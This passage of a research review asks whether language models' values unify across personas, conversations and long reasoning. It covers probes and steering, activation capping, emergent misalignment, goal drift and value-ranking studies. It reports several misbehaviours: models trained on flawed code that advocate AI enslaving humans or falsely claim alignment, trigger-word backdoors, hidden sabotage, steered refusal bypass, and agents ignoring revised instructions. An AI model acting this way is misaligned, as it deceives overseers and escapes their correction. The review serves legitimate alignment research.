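Gemma's personas seem to share a way of representing a task as worth choosing, but they differ on which tasks are worth choosing. The correlation matrix compares the personas' preferences, while moving a probe from one persona to another tests whether they represent those preferences in the same way. Successful transfer is therefore no evidence that their values are converging. For example, the Assistant and the evil persona partly share a way of representing preferences, but their preferences are slightly negatively correlated.

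The same intervention can strengthen different values, depending on which persona is speaking. When Gilg and colleagues pushed Gemma along a preference probe's direction during open-ended answers, a judge's rating of how evil the evil persona was rose from 3.1 to 4.9. The Assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale, but with a stronger push, the Assistant complied with 65% of a set of requests that it had always refused. So a high reading on the probe has no fixed meaning for safety, since it could indicate that the Assistant likes a chemistry lesson or that a villain likes a poisoning.

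Shared machinery might also make consolidation across characters easier, because training that changed it could alter what every persona chooses. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by training the Assistant to value something new, such as brevity, and checking whether the mathematician and the slacker start to value it too.

If a single agent were behind all of a model's personas, probes trained on different personas might all lean towards that agent's preferences. To test this, the researchers controlled for the preferences of the persona each probe was trained on and the persona it was tested on, then checked which other personas' preferences the rest of its predictions resembled. The mathematician's were the closest match, followed by the Assistant's, with Aura's and the strategist's close behind. The researchers conclude that there is no clear attractor independent of persona.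 But their test could detect only an agent whose preferences affect everyday choices between tasks. It could not detect one that didn't care whether its characters wrote stories or solved equations, and interfered only when something important was at stake.

The comparison of seven personas used one model and created the characters with prompts. Results from a larger model were less encouraging. The researchers trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, which put the character in its weights and not only in the prompt. The probes for the Assistant and the sadist each worked well for their own character but not for the other. The Assistant's probe correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the Assistant's preferences at 0.05. Steering also failed on Qwen, moving choices by about 6 percentage points in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, compared with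 94 on Gemma.

Training a character into the weights doesn't always prevent sharing. A probe from the original Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, did better than the similarity of preferences would predict on all eleven character-trained versions that Maiya and colleagues released. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a small model may compress its characters' preferences into a common space, while a large one has room to keep them apart. That would go against the simplest picture of consolidation, in which larger models share more across their personas. But size may not be the cause, because Qwen, unlike Gemma, sends each piece of text through only part of its network.

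### What holds the Assistant in place

When personas differ this much, a model's consistency in everyday use depends on how firmly it stays in its default one. To locate that default among other characters, Lu and colleagues had three open-weight models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, professional roles such as evaluator and consultant were at one end, and roles such as bard and ghost were towards the other. The default persona, the Assistant, was almost at the professional extreme. The researchers define the Assistant Axis as the default's average activation minus the average for the roles.

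Part of this axis exists before a model is trained as an assistant. When the researchers pushed two pretrained-only models along it and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to", the completions mentioned therapists and consultants more often. Post-training seems to form the Assistant largely out of helpful human characters that the network can already represent.

Distance along the axis doesn't measure values. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen 3 32B gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Across all the roles, distance correlated moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52), so roles farther from the Assistant tended to produce more of them, but not always.

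Developers can hold a model near its default with a method called activation capping, which changes an activation **h** as follows:

**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

Here **v** is the Assistant Axis and τ is a threshold near the Assistant's typical position. When the activation falls below the threshold, the formula adds back the missing amount; otherwise it changes nothing. Without capping, the three models gave harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time when prompts assigned them a harmful persona. Capping two of the models at several layers cut the rate by nearly 60% without lowering their scores on tests of ability. A capped model would probably look more consistent across personas even though none of its values had merged, because capping only makes it harder to move the model away from the Assistant.

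Marks and colleagues use a persona selection model to explain how training shapes the default persona. Under this model, training on an example reply should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply in that situation.

They also describe a possibility, which they call the router, that lies between a network whose goals all belong to its characters and one with aims of its own. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users engaged. The network might learn to switch to whichever character holds a particular user's attention, even if none of those characters wants to keep anyone engaged. Persona tests would have trouble detecting this, because each character could have steady and harmless preferences. The drive for engagement would appear only in which character the network chose for each user, and an experimenter who assigns the persona removes that choice.

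The same researchers describe a test that assigns no persona. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user flipping a coin to choose between a task the model likes and one it dislikes, and had the model continue the message. In one version, heads meant a probability problem and tails meant a plan for poisoning a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it gave much higher probabilities to the outcome it preferred, while its pretrained base model usually gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities.

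The Assistant's preferences had affected words attributed to someone else. Marks and colleagues mention that the network itself may have taken on these preferences, or that the Assistant's traits may leak into every character the network writes. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but it would usefully add to the correlation matrix because its prompts don't describe anyone's preferences. If this influence grew over successive models and spread to more kinds of text, it would be better evidence of common values than agreement among personas whose preferences were specified in their prompts.

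### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change a model's character unintentionally. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe a case they first reported in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every reply contained a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks. But it also claimed that AI should enslave humans, and gave violent advice in response to harmless questions. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

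On eight selected questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. But the rate depends on which questions are used. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that it was only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained another model on the same flawed code, but this time the user asked for the flaws, for example to teach a class. The broad misalignment didn't appear. They suspect that the difference comes from the intent that the code implies. This fits the persona selection model well, since someone who secretly plants flaws is more likely to be malicious in other ways than someone who supplies them for a class. The result complicates the reading that a narrow habit had turned into a value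 with wide scope, which is the kind of change that people who worry about consolidation expect.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* finds a small set of persona-related directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that exists before the harmful training that leads to emergent misalignment. Removing these directions throughout that training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. When the directions were added to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

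*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after misaligned training. The training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

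A simple change to a villainous persona doesn't explain other results. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained one model separately on six kinds of harmful data. Some versions behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while identifying as aligned AI systems. Either the second group's persona hadn't fully changed, or the new persona was lying about being aligned.

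The misbehaviour also varies across questions. Betley and colleagues found more of it when questions resembled the training data, for example when they asked for answers as Python code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations from before the harmful training partly predict how badly a model will answer each question. So a model's existing response to a question seems to affect whether it misbehaves on that question after the training.

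### A broader value or a different character

A model trained on insecure code might begin to give gardeners dangerous advice about pesticides. Its values may have broadened, so that a tendency to harm people who ask for code now covers everyone who asks for help. Or the training may have switched the model to another character, one that the network could already play and that was always willing to harm gardeners, in which case the characters' values haven't changed.

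*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises two results by Soligo and colleagues that could support either reading. Models trained on different narrow datasets shift in nearly the same direction, and training seems to find a broad solution more easily than a narrow one. This resembles the pull towards simplicity that Ngo expects to unify values. But a broad solution might be easy to find because the model already has a suitable villainous persona. Betley and colleagues describe the resulting harm as diffuse and not directed at a goal, which fits an unpleasant character better than a single value pursued across many situations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested.

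Traits unrelated to harm could help show whether training changed a model's values or gave it a new character. Marks and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to use archaic bird names, which then stated that the United States has 38 states. No value connects bird names with the number of states, but a nineteenth-century author would use those names and give that number. If training on insecure code also made a model sarcastic or theatrical on harmless subjects, that would similarly suggest a new character. The sarcasm features that Vetter and colleagues found are only weak evidence of this, because a model can use sarcasm to hurt people.

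A more decisive test would compare persona preferences before and after the narrow training. Researchers could score the same tasks for the Assistant, a gardener, a mathematician and an evil persona in both the original and the trained model. If training had only switched the default character, the new default should score tasks much as the original model's evil persona did, while the gardener and the mathematician kept their old preferences. If a value had become general across personas, the gardener and the mathematician should also rate harmful tasks higher than before, while still preferring gardening and proofs.

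The descriptions of these personas would have to leave out their attitude to harm, because otherwise the model's obedience to the prompt could hide the change. The researchers would also need a model trained on secure code for comparison, since any further training might change preferences a little. The result could also be mixed, with the default persona changing most and the others only slightly. The size of the change in each persona would then be more informative than a verdict for one side.

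Probe transfer could then show whether the character was new. Half of the training data for the sadistic version of Qwen was misaligned medical and financial replies, a kind of data that causes emergent misalignment. The near-zero transfer between that model and the Assistant suggests that training built partly new machinery for forming preferences, rather than just selecting an existing character. To check this, researchers could prompt the original Qwen to play a sadist and train a probe on that persona. If this probe predicted the trained sadist's preferences well, the character was probably already available in the original model.

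Researchers would need to run these comparisons in settings that resemble the harmful training as well as in ordinary conversation. *Knowingly Wrong* recounts work by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in harmless data hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but the misalignment still appeared on prompts that resembled the training. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the user's message. Without that word, a persona test would measure the familiar Assistant and could miss the other character.

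## Tests over longer reasoning and conversation

In most of the tests of wording and persona, the model makes a choice near the start of a conversation. In practice, a model may reason for thousands of words, or exchange dozens of messages, before making a choice that matters. The extra length could lead it to reconcile its values. For example, a model asked about the bad novel might reason that honest feedback is kindest to the writer in the long run, and then answer the same way in every setting. The model might also drift from honesty towards kindness as the writer confides in it. Or it might vary more between attempts, choosing honesty on one and kindness on the next, because longer reasoning has more points where it could go either way.

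Only reconciliation would be a sign of consolidation. A reader can't tell from a single long answer whether it has happened, so researchers have to compare many attempts.

### Steady errors and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much models vary between attempts. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", whose actions serve no goal at all. They split a model's average squared error into two parts:

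error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far the separate attempts scatter around that average. Suppose an AI agent should leave a user's files alone, which counts as 0, while deleting all of them counts as 1. Two invented agents each make four attempts:

| Attempts | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
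|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The first agent deletes most of the files every time, so its error is all bias. The second sometimes leaves the files alone and sometimes deletes them all, and half of its error is variance.

If each attempt at a task is either right or wrong, and a model goes wrong in a share *p* of them, its error is *p*, its squared bias is *p*², and its error incoherence is 1 − *p*. An agent that sabotages a task once in 20 attempts therefore has an error incoherence of 0.95. High incoherence doesn't rule out a hidden goal, because the agent would score the same whether the sabotage was an accident or it had a steady aim that it acted on only when nobody seemed to be watching.

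### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included MMLU, SWE-bench, the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, and questions about how an AI would behave, such as whether it would accept changes to its training goals. The team collected at least 30 attempts per question. For MMLU and GPQA, it used ten prompts with different example questions and collected three attempts with each, so the variance on those two benchmarks includes some sensitivity to context as well as chance.

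Error incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions on all of these tasks. Models also reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could have caused the rise. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent. The same thing happened on SWE-bench when they split attempts by the number of actions.

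They also increased the reasoning budget, a setting that controls how much a model thinks. This improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model but Sonnet 4. Length by itself therefore probably doesn't make models erratic, since a larger budget would then have made them worse. More likely, a model reasons for unusually long when it gets stuck, and it resolves the difficulty differently each time. This fits with the ladder study's finding that reasoning made most models more orderly, since turning reasoning on is more like raising the budget than like getting stuck.

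Averaging several of o4-mini's answers on GPQA also made its errors less scattered. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. If a company ran every query ten times and returned the average, its product would look more consistent even though the model's values had not changed.

### The mixed effect of scale

On easy MMLU questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, error incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although the trend was noisy. It also rose with size in Gemma 3 models, but not in Llama 3 models.

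Error incoherence can rise with model size even as variance falls, if squared bias falls faster. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2, while a large one has 0.1 for both. The large model has half the variance, but its error incoherence is a half instead of a third. This is roughly what happened on the hardest questions.

It also happened when Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger networks learned the correct target before they could reach it reliably. As further support, the researchers cite a survey in which five people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, humans and institutions by intelligence, and six other people ranked them by coherence. Those that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent, but the survey only measured people's impressions.

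In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They still worry about models coherently pursuing badly chosen goals that developers did train for.

Error incoherence can't directly measure whether values are unified, because calculating it requires a known right answer. Tests can check whether a software bug has been fixed, but there is no such test for whether honesty matters more than kindness. Low variance is also different from unity. A model can be steady within each role while its values differ between roles, and a model with a single dominant value could have high variance if it was bad at working out which action served that value.

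The questions about AI behaviour come closest to measuring values, since each has an answer that the researchers count as safe. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. However, the published multiple-choice results leave out sets of questions with no noticeable trend, so they can't show how common the trend is. The researchers also removed the answer options and measured how much the models' free answers differed in meaning. They report every set for that version, and with few exceptions the answers varied more when the models reasoned for longer.

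### Short answers and long ones

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, checked whether models reveal the same values in a forced choice, where they answer with a single letter, as in the several paragraphs of argument that people often want from them. They tested versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2 7B and OLMo 7B from before and after alignment training, a part of post-training.

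For the short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosing it supports honesty, courage and love, among other values, while keeping quiet supports privacy and independence. The researchers scored 301 values with a system designed for rating players in team games, and a value's score rose when the model chose the action that supported it. For the long answers, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those it found most important. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier scored higher.

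The two sets of scores correlated only weakly. Alignment training generally raised the correlation modestly, but it stayed low for Mistral and OLMo. Long answers also disagreed with one another, though the values in answers with 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than they matched those in answers with 5. On 63 questions about public issues such as crime and automation, long answers of different lengths agreed less than they did on everyday dilemmas, and alignment training didn't reliably improve agreement.

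Some of the gap between short and long answers probably comes from the scoring. If a model says in a short answer that Emma should disclose, the scoring credits love as much as honesty, even if love played no part in the choice. In a long answer, the model might lead with honesty and never mention love. Comparing long answers of different lengths avoids this problem because they are all scored the same way.

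Random variation weakens correlations too. Under the standard formula, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by √(*r*₁ × *r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations between repeats of each test. If repeats of the short test correlated at 0.8 and repeats of the long test at 0.5, the observed correlation would be only 0.63 even if both tests measured identical values. Nair and Wang repeated the long test ten times and found that alignment training made the repeats more alike. The better match between short and long answers after training may therefore partly reflect steadier long answers. All five models are also small by current standards, and the study doesn't show whether the gap closes as models become more capable.

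### How one answer affects the next

Once a model has answered a question, its answer becomes part of the context for the next one. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) measured how the earlier answer affects the next in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. He wrote yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. In otherwise identical conversations, he inserted either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question, then measured how likely the model was to say yes to the second.

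In 21 of the models, changing the first answer shifted the probability that the second answer was yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the remaining model, Qwen3-0.6B, the shift was 71 points. A model that answers a questionnaire in one sitting could therefore give consistent answers that it wouldn't give if asked each question separately.

In 15 of the 19 models trained to follow instructions, answering yes to one question made a yes to the next less likely for most pairs of questions. This can be consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport might well deny that it's mainly a hobby. But the direction of the shift also depended on the role the model was given. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 answered as a member of the public taking a survey, the first answer shifted the second in the same direction for 12% of pairs, compared with 81% when it answered as a helpful assistant. The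 logical relations between the questions were the same in both roles, so they can't explain the difference.

The models' activations also suggest that the models weren't mainly working out what their first answers implied. In each model, Armstrong found one direction shared by questions about activities, foods, animals and social groups. Removing it left at most 17% of the effect. The direction seems to carry part of a general tendency to say yes or no, since removing it also changed some answers to questions that the models answered on their own.

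These were quick judgements with no visible reasoning, few of them had much to do with values, and the models hadn't written the first answers themselves. The effect might differ in size for a considered choice between honesty and kindness. But any study that asks several value questions in one conversation could have the same problem, which it can avoid by starting a new conversation for each question.

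### Representations that change during a conversation

Conversation also affects internal measurements. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B's representations that separates true answers from false ones. They trained a linear predictor on basic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and tracked its output as a conversation developed.

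In the first conversation, the user announced a game of opposite day, and two reversed answers followed as examples. False answers then scored higher than true ones on the factuality direction, and a similar direction for ethics also reversed. These directions may only have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore trained a new factuality predictor on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to separate truth from the expected answer.

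This sturdier predictor still reversed in longer conversations, but only on the subject under discussion. One conversation was about whether the model is conscious, and in another the model talked about chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The model's accuracy changed in the same way:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | Accuracy after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
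| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |
| General facts, after either conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |

These results probably don't reflect a lasting change of belief. Lampinen and colleagues got them by replaying conversations that Gemma hadn't taken part in. When they gave it a script in which two models argued about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science-fiction stories on similar subjects had much less effect. The researchers think the model's representations adapt to whatever role the conversation gives it.

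The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma changed less than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version hardly changed. If this holds more widely, larger models adapt more to the conversation, which is the opposite of what one would expect if models settled on a single set of values as they got larger. But the study used few conversations, and its evidence on ethics comes from the opposite-day game, in which the model was told to reverse its answers.

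A preference probe like those of Gilg and colleagues, if trained on short prompts, may be misleading at message forty even if it was accurate at message one. Lampinen and colleagues also found that pushing activations along the same direction could have opposite effects on behaviour at different points in a conversation. Researchers who want to use a probe to track values over time should first check that it still predicts the model's choices late in a conversation.

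### Drift in conversation

Drift is a change that builds up or lasts, unlike a role that a model can drop in the next message. It can also reverse. Lu and colleagues found that some writing conversations began away from the default Assistant and moved back towards it. In *Model vs. User*, four ways of steering a model all moved it towards valuing power for the first three or four turns, but with one of them it had returned to favouring universalism by turn 7. That reversal would not have been visible in an average over the whole conversation.

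*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports much more stability. It gave models personas with particular values and followed them through a series of simulated conversations. Only 1.9% of personas drifted by its stricter criterion when GPT-4o played them, and 6.4% when Gemma-4-E4B did. The larger problem was that models struggled to maintain moderate values, and many personas with moderate values moved towards traditional values and a concern with security.

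Its method probably understates drift. It takes a persona's values over the first two conversations as the starting point and compares them with the persona's values over its entire history, which includes those two. The earlier conversations therefore dilute a late change. A change within the first two conversations becomes part of the starting point, and *Model vs. User* found that models' values moved in the early turns.

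### Drift in long tasks

A related question is whether agents that work on their own keep to an assigned goal. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this over more than 100,000 tokens of context, and every agent they evaluated showed some tendency to drift when it faced competing goals.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same stock-trading simulation with newer models. The system prompt tells the agent to maximise profit, for example, while messages from stakeholders press it to reduce emissions. Drift at each step is:

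drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its budget in line with the goal and 20% against it has a drift of 0.2. A drift of 0 means complete adherence, and 1 means the agent has switched entirely to the other goal.

Over 30 steps, only GPT-4o-mini drifted beyond minor fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and GPT-5-mini did so only when the prompt clearly stated that the whole budget, including existing stocks, had to serve it.

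In another test, the agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the system prompt to ask for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. On a test of loyalty to the original goal, they would have looked perfectly stable. They may have persisted because they were following the pattern of their earlier actions, the same kind of carry-over that Armstrong measured between answers.

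Goal drift differs from value drift because someone else chose the goal. An agent can pursue profit for 30 steps out of obedience, whatever else it favours. The direction of drift may reveal more about the agent's values. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents instructions that conflicted with one of two competing values, such as security and convenience. Across three pairs of values and three models, the agents abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy more readily than instructions that protected them. The agents tended to violate instructions more often as context built up, especially when comments in the code argued for doing so.

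These agents seem to have drifted towards values they already had. If agents drifted towards the same few values regardless of their task and instructions, and newer models did so more often, this would be better evidence of consolidation than a low drift score. But the study did little to isolate causes, and the agents may have learned that security rules usually outrank other instructions in professional coding.

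### A design that separates the effects

Researchers could adapt the split that Hägele and colleagues used to questions with no right answer by comparing a model with itself. They would give the model the same choice many times in each of several contexts. If the model chooses frankness about the novel at a rate *p* in one context, the variance of its choices there is *p*(1 − *p*). The total variance is the average variance within contexts plus the variance of the rates across contexts.

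Suppose a model chooses frankness 90% of the time in a fresh conversation, 90% after a long software log, and 30% after an equally long talk about the writer's troubles. Its overall rate is 70%, so its total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, 0.13 comes from variation within contexts and 0.08 from differences between them. A model that chose frankness 70% of the time in all three contexts would have the same total variance, but all of it would be within contexts, because its rate of frankness wouldn't depend on the context.

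Each source of variation needs its own comparison:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers and long answers, each in fresh conversations | The question and everything before it | Reasoning or writing at length changes the choice |
| A personal conversation and an irrelevant text of equal length | The amount of context | The content of the conversation changes the choice |
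| A question asked alone and the same question asked after others | The earlier conversation | Earlier answers carry over |
| A question asked during a role and after the role ends | The history up to that point | The role was responsible, if the original choice returns |

For the third comparison, researchers can save a conversation at message forty and ask each question in a separate copy. They should also assign the length of reasoning at random. If they instead sort answers by how long the model happened to reason, they will mix the effect of length with the effect of getting stuck.

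Every comparison needs repeated samples. With 30 attempts, the observed rate typically differs from a true rate of 70% by about 8 percentage points through chance alone, so a smaller difference between two contexts is little evidence of a real one. Related questions about honesty and kindness would also help, because a model could answer consistently about the novel without having resolved the conflict between the two values more generally.

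If reasoning reconciles a model's values, longer reasoning should reduce the variance in its answers both between contexts and within them. Drift would increase the variance between contexts, and mere scatter would increase the variance within them. Separate copies of the model might also reach firm but different conclusions, which would look like indecision if researchers pooled their answers. Researchers can detect this by continuing the conversation with each copy from its own conclusions and asking it the same question several times in separate branches.

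## Whether measured values predict behaviour

Most of the tests so far compare a model's answers with its other answers. A model that ranks honesty above kindness in every wording, persona and conversation may only have a settled way of answering that kind of question. If a value governs a model's choices, measuring it should make it possible to predict what the model will do in new situations. If it doesn't, even perfectly stable answers may be weak evidence of consolidation.

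Researchers who test whether measured values predict behaviour differ in what they count as behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models usually name their top-scoring painting when asked an open question, so the behaviour in that test was just another answer. Other researchers have looked at replies to real users, choices in imagined emergencies, and moves in games with payoffs.

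### Values in everyday use

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 real conversations between users and Anthropic's Claude, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for judgement and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list the values the assistant showed in each. For example, if a user complained that their job didn't match their role and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the list might include "personal agency".

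The lists contained 3,307 different values, with about four mentions per conversation. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of conversations, professionalism in 22.9%, transparency in 17.4%, clarity in 16.6% and thoroughness in 14.3%. These five made up nearly a quarter of all mentions, and transparency and helpfulness varied least from task to task. Most of the other values were rare, and many appeared mainly in particular tasks. "Healthy boundaries" was disproportionately common in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics.

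The frequency of a few broad values doesn't show that they control the thousands of narrow ones, because a value can appear often without determining what the model does. Clarity seldom conflicts with what a user wants, so its frequency mostly reflects the assistant's job. The number of narrow values is no more informative, because "historical accuracy" and "transparency" could be two names for one tendency. Some of the values may not be the model's, since, as Huang and colleagues point out, it's unclear whether "religious devotion" should count as Claude's value when it writes a prayer for a user.

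Six reviewers checked the method on 80 conversations and accepted 98.8% of the lists of Claude's values. But they were judging lists that Claude had already made, and nobody tested whether the reviewers agreed with one another. To protect privacy, the researchers worked with aggregate statistics and not individual conversations, so they couldn't check whether Claude resolved the same conflict in the same way for two different users, as a test of consistency would need to.

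The most revealing conversations may be the 3.0% in which Claude strongly resisted the user. Claude stated its values more openly when it resisted or redirected someone, and in these conversations its values seem to have affected the outcome. But most of these users wanted something that probably broke Anthropic's usage policy, so a trained rule against such requests could explain the resistance equally well.

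A developer can run this kind of study on its own traffic, but only after releasing a model. Anthropic published the list of values and their frequencies, and Huang and colleagues suggest that comparing models in this way could strengthen developers' transparency reports. To help detect consolidation, these reports would have to give the frequencies for each task across successive models. Otherwise, a shift in use from relationship advice to coding would look like a change in Claude's values.

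### Putting values in conflict

For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs of values from the list in *Values in the Wild*. They had three models write requests for which no reply could satisfy both values in a pair. In one request, the user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. The models also wrote versions in which the user already leans towards one value. This produced more than 410,000 requests.

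Twelve models answered a set of requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and placed each model's reply on the scale. The researchers then selected 43,960 varied requests on which the models disagreed strongly. The selected requests are therefore good for showing how models differ, but poor for revealing a value they all share.

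The researchers wanted to find faults in the documents that developers write to describe how a model should behave. Five of the models came from OpenAI, which trains its models to follow one such document. AI judges flagged all five replies as possible violations of that document in 9.7% of the cases where the five models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. So contradictory or vague guidance during training may be the reason a model's choices seem inconsistent.

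Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, used the 43,960 requests to rank 3,302 values for each model. They treated each request as a contest between its two values and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, with a correction for slanted wording. To test the rankings, they fitted the Bradley–Terry model to 90% of the requests, predicted the winners in the other 10%, and repeated this with 50 random splits.

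The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o, 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o was much more predictable (92.0%) when Mazeika and colleagues had it pick between A and B than when it wrote replies to users, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

Even the high figures need a stronger baseline than guessing. The list includes values such as "manipulation" and "ethical negligence", so a predictor that used only which labels sound bad would beat 50%. A predictor that used only which way the user leaned might also beat it.

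The scoring can also count one value as the winner when the reply served neither. In one example, a volunteer on a cold case asked how police recover deleted files, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance. The reply scored 0 for "experience sharing" and 2 for "legal justice", so legal justice wins if the higher score decides. Refusals could also make a model harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that o3 refused outright much more often than other models, and o3 was among the least predictable.

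### From single replies to conversations and refusals

A ranking based on single replies is more useful if it also predicts what a model does in a longer exchange. Hua and colleagues tested this with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one AI system holds conversations with another and a grader scores the transcripts. They chose four models whose rankings had predicted held-out requests well. Claude Opus 4.5 selected 20 pairs of values for which the rankings predicted a clear preference, and the researchers ran each pair four times.

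In all four models, the higher-ranked value scored higher in conversation more often than chance. The result was weakest for GPT-4.1-mini, which had smaller gaps between its values. For example, its strength for "dramatic craft" was 1.73 higher than its strength for "narrative restraint", so under the Bradley–Terry formula dramatic craft should win about 85% of the time. For Grok-4 the gap was 7.10, which makes a win almost certain. The rankings were less reliable at predicting which of two models would favour a value more, and worked for only some pairs of models.

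This is evidence that strong preferences carry over from single replies to conversations. But the researchers had chosen the most predictable models and the clearest preferences, and the AI system holding the conversations knew which values to probe. The test doesn't show whether a model's ranking would predict its choices in situations that weren't designed to reveal that ranking.

The rankings did not predict behaviour in a test more closely related to safety. Hua and colleagues wrote ten borderline requests, then rewrote each one to appeal to a value that one of the four models ranked highly, such as "academic excellence" for Grok-4. If these values guided decisions about refusing, the models should have complied more often with the rewritten requests, but across all the models they did not.

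The one exception was Grok-4, which complied more often with a larger set of requests that Claude had written (p = 0.02), but not with the handwritten ones. With four models and two sets of requests, there is about a 15% chance of at least one result this strong even if the appeals had no effect.

Hua and colleagues suggest that training has given the models something like hard rules about refusing, which override their other values. If so, a value could win most comparisons with other values and still not affect the decisions that matter most for safety. Another explanation is that the appeals weren't convincing. A model that values academic excellence, for example, has no reason to write insults just because a user mentions scholarship.

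### General principles and particular cases

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied the distinction to language models by writing 23 general questions, each with several concrete cases. For example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In concrete cases where it controlled a car about to hit five pedestrians, it chose to swerve if that meant hitting one person, but not if it meant hitting two.

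For each question, the researchers measured how often a model chose a principle in ten rewordings of the general question, and how often it made the matching choice in the concrete cases:

deviation = |share of cases that follow the principle − share of general answers that endorse it|

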